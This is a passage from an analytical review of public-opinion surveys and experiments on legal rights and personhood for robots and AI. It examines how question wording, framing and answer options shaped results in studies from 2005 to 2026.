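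The members were also an unusual group. Their political views varied, with only 10 percent choosing the plain label "libertarian" in 2005 (Hughes 2006, *Politics of the WTA*), but 90 percent of respondents to the association's next survey were male (Reynolds 2008, *Transhumanists as Nihilists*). People who join such an association have presumably also thought about intelligent machines more than most. Nobody asked the transhumanists and the Japanese sample the same question, so we can't tell how much of the 61-point gap comes from the people and how much from the wording.

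In another of the five publications, Spence and colleagues measured willingness to sign a petition rather than agreement with a right. The petition called for a United Nations working group on robot rights, and 46 percent were willing to sign it. A person asked some participants to sign, and the humanoid robot Pepper asked others. People might sign such a petition because they support robot rights, because they think a committee should look into the matter, or because it's awkward to refuse.

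### Eleven rights on Mechanical Turk

The fifth publication is the most useful because it reports an experiment. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 US residents on Mechanical Turk how far they agreed with statements about 11 possible rights, on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), with 0 for neither. Participants then read cards about legal personhood and rated the rights again.

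| Right | Before reading | After reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruel treatment and punishment | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 | 0.21 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 | 0.14 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 | 0.17 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 | 0.20 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 | 0.28 |
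| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 | 0.29 |
| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 | 0.30 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 | 0.32 |

The first figure for contracts is missing its minus sign in the article, which must be a mistake because the same sentence describes participants as mostly opposed.

Protection from cruelty was the only right with an average above neutral, and only slightly above. The right to life was among the least popular, although killing is usually considered worse than cruelty. Similarly, De Graaf and colleagues later found that answers about permanent shutdown went together with answers about voting rather than answers about abuse. People may oppose cruelty to robots but still insist that someone be able to turn them off.

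None of the 11 rights is a right not to be owned, sold or experimented on. Lima and colleagues based two items, on pay and choice of occupation, on the comparison between robots and slaves, but they didn't ask about ownership, the central feature of slavery. They suggest that participants rejected pay for robots because people don't want extra costs after buying a machine that is their property. That is plausible, but it assumes an attitude to ownership that they could have measured with one more item.

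Over half of the participants had university or college as their highest level of education, and 48 percent called themselves liberal, compared with 28 percent conservative. So the researchers repeated the study with 164 people who matched the US population on gender, age and region. The two samples ranked the rights similarly, with a correlation of 0.86 before reading and 0.66 afterwards. This suggests the ranking isn't peculiar to Mechanical Turk. The repeat is weaker evidence about the level of support, which the researchers chose not to compare because the survey looked different on the second platform.

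### What the word "right" does

The researchers also wrote each statement in three ways and randomly varied which one a participant saw:

- *Direct* statements made the machine the subject, as in "Robots should receive payment for their work."
- *Explicit* statements added the word "right", as in "Robots should have the right to be paid for their work."
- *Indirect* statements were about what people may do, as in "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots."

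When a description or wording changes the answer while the issue stays the same, psychologists call it a framing effect. Protection from cruelty shows the clearest one. Participants who saw the explicit version supported it less than those who saw either of the others, by at least 0.39 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary.)

The explicit version lowered scores enough to reverse the result. In the before-and-after comparison for cruelty, a change of 0.038 points corresponds to 0.028 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.038/0.028 = 1.36 points. The explicit version scored at least 0.39 standard deviations lower than the others, which is 0.39 × 1.36 = 0.53 points. If a third of participants saw each version, an overall average of 0.17 means that the explicit version averaged about −0.18 or less and the other two about 0.35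 or more.

So the one right that participants supported probably lost that support once it was worded as a right. Lima and colleagues conclude that people think cruelty to machines is unacceptable but don't see a right as a reasonable way to prevent it. This is the best experimental evidence that questions about rights can miss real concern. But the article's example of the explicit wording is rather clumsy ("Robots should have the right against cruel punishment or treatment"), and some participants may have reacted to that.

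Using the word "right" lowered support for free speech, privacy and nationality, but raised it for copyright and, very slightly, for pay. Perhaps people read "the rights granted under copyright law" as an ordinary legal phrase, but associate a robot's "right to freedom of speech" with a constitution.

Some of the other differences are hard to call framing effects, because the statements make different proposals. Support for contracts was at least 0.46 standard deviations higher with the indirect wording "Valid contracts can have robots as parties", which reads more like a description of the law than a demand to change it. Indirect wording lowered support for the right to life, which is unsurprising because a rule that no one may turn off a robot would forbid even an emergency stop, while a "right to life" leaves room for exceptions, as it does for humans.

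Support did not differ significantly overall between statements about "robots" and statements about "AI programs", although participants were slightly more willing to let AI programs sue and be sued. Calling the machines "fully autonomous" increased support by only 0.10 standard deviations before participants read the cards and 0.17 afterwards.

A description can matter more when people have the machine in front of them. In a 2016 experiment by Chernyak and Gary, which Sentience Institute summarises, 80 children aged 5 and 7 played with a robot dog. The experimenters described it either as moving by itself or as remote-controlled. Children who thought it moved by itself attributed more feeling to it and were more likely to raise moral concerns. Unlike the adults, these children used the description to interpret behaviour they could see.

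### A minute and a half of reading

Between the two rounds of ratings, each participant read one of four sets of cards, chosen at random. All four sets presented legal personhood as flexible. Participants spent an average of 98 seconds on their cards and then answered a question about the main message. Those who got it wrong had to read the cards again.

| Message of the cards | Participants | Shift in support (standard deviations) |
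|---|---|---|
| Some non-human entities, such as companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River, already have rights | 306 | 0.44 |
| Legal personhood is not only for humans | 296 | 0.28 |
| Scholars disagree about what an entity needs in order to qualify | 286 | 0.14 |
| Women, enslaved people and children have had fewer rights than other people | 382 | 0.13 |

These numbers are probably too high as estimates of the information's effect, because every participant read cards in favour of a broad view of personhood. No group read about something unrelated, so we can't tell how much the answers would have changed if people had just rated the same rights twice. Participants could also guess how the researchers hoped their answers would change.

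Lima and colleagues consider this problem minor, partly because the shifts were consistently positive. But we would expect the same pattern if people were trying to be helpful after reading one-sided material. Their other reason, that participants took time to read the cards, is also weak, because careful readers are more likely to notice what the researchers are looking for.

The comparison between the sets of cards is sounder because participants received their set at random. Examples of non-human rights-holders (companies and rivers) raised the average rating by 0.41 points, and examples from human history raised it by 0.13. Even if answering twice caused all of the smaller increase, the non-human examples would still have added 0.28 points, a real but modest effect on a scale that spans four points.

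The three largest shifts were for the rights to sue (0.60 points), make contracts (0.58) and hold assets (0.55). The cards had explicitly mentioned suing and contracts as rights of companies, so participants may have reasonably concluded that these rights are less exclusive than they had thought. That could explain the shifts even if participants felt no more concern for robots.

The result for cruelty supports this reading. None of the four sets changed it significantly, probably because the cards had nothing to do with cruelty. Knowing that a company can sign a contract is no reason to think that a robot can suffer. The researchers suggest that the average had little room to rise because it was already positive, but it was only 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2.

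The information didn't create a majority for any of the rights either. No right's average moved from negative to positive, though copyright came very close (−0.03) among those who read about non-human rights-holders. Of the participants who opposed the rights on average at the start, 17 percent were in favour on average by the end, but someone who started just below neutral could make that change by moving two of the 11 answers one step each. The researchers don't report how many people went from support to opposition.

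Most participants finished the survey in about six minutes, so the second round of ratings measured opinion almost immediately after they read the cards. The shift could fade within a day. The researchers suggest that longer exposure in real life might produce a larger change, and that the public may soon support some rights, including copyright. But outside an experiment, people also hear arguments that robot rights would help companies avoid responsibility or distract from human needs. The researchers recognise that their cards were mostly one-sided and leave the effect of opposing arguments for future work.

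### A tool or a person?

The newest American figure is close to the bottom of the review's range. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,585 people by the polling company Noble Predictive Insights from June 1 to 4, 2026. Among registered voters, 11 percent thought that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, 77 percent thought that AI should always be a tool under human control, and 12 percent weren't sure.

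People aged 18 to 29 were the age group most supportive of legal rights or personhood, at 21 percent. If they made up about 15 percent of the sample, which is a guess, support among everyone older would have been about 9 percent. People under 35 were also more supportive in the 2020 experiment. Neither result shows whether young adults will keep this view, but in both, even young adults mostly rejected legal rights for AI.

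Black respondents were also more supportive than most groups: 24 percent favoured legal rights or personhood and 62 percent chose "tool". Party made almost no difference, with 11 percent of both Democrats and Republicans favouring legal rights or personhood. But in the 2020 experiment, liberals and moderates were more supportive than conservatives. A five-step scale can distinguish mild from strong opposition, whereas mild and strong opponents in the poll all chose "tool".

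The poll shows that American voters don't want AI to become a legal person. It had no option for people who want AI to have protection without personhood, so it doesn't show that voters think people may treat an AI system however they like. If asked about dogs, most people would surely also choose human control rather than legal personhood, but they would still want cruelty to dogs to be a crime.

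The two answers each combine separate issues. "Tool" combines a view about control with a view about legal status, but something can have legal status and still be under human control, as a company does. The other answer combines "legal rights", which could mean only protection from abuse, with full personhood. Shen's question had a similar fault because it combined owning and selling, but hardly anyone objected to either. The combination could matter much more in the poll, because a respondent who would accept a narrow law against tormenting sentient machines has to decide whether this counts as personhood, and "tool" or "not sure" may well seem the safer choice.

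Many of the adolescents in Shen's study who objected to hitting the robot but not to owning it would presumably have chosen "tool", and the results would then not have shown their objection to hitting it.

### When the question says that the AI can feel

The poll described AI systems as "advanced" but didn't say whether they could feel anything. In their 2024 survey, Dreksler and colleagues instead asked US adults and AI researchers about an AI system that the respondent was confident had subjective experience. Respondents separately rated various protections, rights and responsibilities for such a system.

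Both groups' support for legal protection can be reconciled with the poll, because someone can consistently want legal protection for a machine that can feel and want present-day software to remain a tool. Autonomy and political rights, which were among the least popular items, are also closer than legal protection to what most people understand by personhood.

The researchers were less willing than the public to grant "computing rights", such as updates and access to energy (35 percent in favour, compared with 49 percent). The two groups didn't differ significantly on whether to protect an AI system's welfare for its own sake. Strong majorities of both thought that such systems should have responsibilities, including being honest and treating others well, so people seem more willing to impose duties on a machine with feelings than to grant it freedoms.

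Respondents had to assume that the question of whether an AI system had subjective experience was settled. That is a lot to assume, since both groups put the chance that we could tell at a median of only 60 percent. The survey therefore doesn't show what they would want in the more likely case that experts disagree.

Small changes in wording also mattered within this survey. Each respondent judged seven statements, chosen at random from 14, about what AI developers and governments should do. Among the public, 41 percent agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 31 percent disagreed. When the statement was that governments should ban it, 31 percent agreed and 41 percent disagreed. Many people evidently think companies shouldn't build such AI but don't want the state to forbid it. Most of the public (85 percent) wanted developers to introduce safeguards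 now, but the statement didn't specify whether these were to protect people or AI systems, so this isn't evidence of concern for AI.

Other surveys have found much more support for a ban. In the AIMS survey in late 2024, 57 percent of the Prolific participants supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Dreksler and colleagues' US sample also came from Prolific, earlier that year, but only 31 percent agreed with a government ban. Some of this gap comes from how the researchers counted. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 41 percent disagreed with a ban and 28 percent neither agreed nor disagreed or said they didn't know. Excluding that 28 percent raises support to 31/(31 + 41), or 43 percent. The remaining 14 points could come from the term "sentient", from the explicit mention of governments or from something else.

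The answer options also mattered for forecasts. Dreksler and colleagues asked some members of the public for the chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2100, and the median answer was 60 percent. They asked others for the year in which the chance would reach 90 percent, and the median was 2075. Taken literally, the second group was far more confident. But that group couldn't answer "never", which the researchers warn may have made its forecasts too early. A test on the full set of fitted forecasts found no significant difference between the two versions, so the effect may be limited to questions about high probabilities.

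### Comparing the questions

The main questions put to adults about legal rights differ in five ways that could affect the result. The table compares these questions, along with the two extremes from the 2021 review. A dash means the review's summaries don't give the detail.

| Survey | Present or future | Described as able to feel? | Robot or AI | Protection or personhood | Could people avoid choosing? | Result |
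|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2008 | Future | No | Robot | Rights like those of fetuses or coma patients | – | 9.4% agreed |
| Transhumanists, 2005 | Hypothetical | Yes, and harmless | Robot | Human rights | – | 70% supported |
| Lima and colleagues, 2020 | Not specified | No | Both, at random | Both, as separate items | Neutral midpoint | Only protection from cruelty above neutral |
| Martínez and Winter, 2021 | Hypothetical | Yes | AI | Personhood and lawsuits | "It depends" or not enough knowledge, counted in the total | 33% personhood, 35% lawsuits |
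| AIMS, 2023 | Hypothetical | Yes | AI | Legal rights | "No opinion", left out of the total | 38% supported |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Hypothetical | Yes, with confidence | AI | Both, as separate items | Neutral midpoint on the policy questions | 49% of the public for computing rights |
| The Center Square, 2026 | Future | No | AI | A tool, or legal rights and personhood | "Not sure", counted in the total | 11% for rights or personhood |

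The difference between a robot and an AI program is probably the least important one for legal rights. Lima and colleagues assigned the two terms at random and found no overall effect, so the poll's figure probably isn't low because it asked about AI rather than robots. In the conjoint experiment, however, having a body clearly affected judgments about harm.

Answers depend more on whether the question is about protection or personhood. The same participants in the 2020 experiment supported protection from cruelty and opposed all ten other rights, and the random variation in wording shows that a protection can lose support when it is called a "right". The AIMS respondents were also much more willing to respect sentient AI than to give it legal rights. Protection from cruelty and the other rights are different proposals, so the contrast between them isn't itself a framing effect, but it does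 mean that a poll about personhood can't be used to measure attitudes to mistreatment.

It is unclear whether describing an AI as sentient increases support for giving it legal rights. In surveys that describe the AI as sentient, about a third of people support legal rights or personhood, compared with 11 percent in the 2026 poll, which didn't describe it that way. Experiments on harm show that people are more protective of a robot when it is described as able to feel, but none of the surveys randomly varied the description while asking about legal rights. The surveys also differed in year, sample and answer options, any of which could account for part of the gap.

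People can also assume that an AI is sentient when a question doesn't mention sentience. In the 2024 survey, a majority of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, but most of the AI researchers did not. If a pollster asked about rights for "an AI that can do a therapist's job", much of the public would therefore picture a machine that can feel, while most of the researchers would picture one that can't.

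In the 2026 poll, 88 percent of voters chose one of the two positions, including 11 percent who favoured legal rights or personhood. Leaving out the undecided, as the AIMS researchers did, raises support from 11 to 12.5 percent, a small part of the gap to 38 percent. This calculation doesn't show how people would have answered without a "not sure" option, because those who were unsure might not divide in the same way as everyone else.

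There is hardly any evidence on whether people answer differently about present and future systems. All the surveys in the table ask about future or imaginary machines, or leave the time open, and no experiment has varied this on its own. Changes in AI between surveys also complicate the comparison. When Lima and colleagues asked about "AI programs" in 2020, few of their participants could have had a long conversation with one. Most voters in 2026 could easily have done so, and might well have had such a program in mind when they chose "tool".
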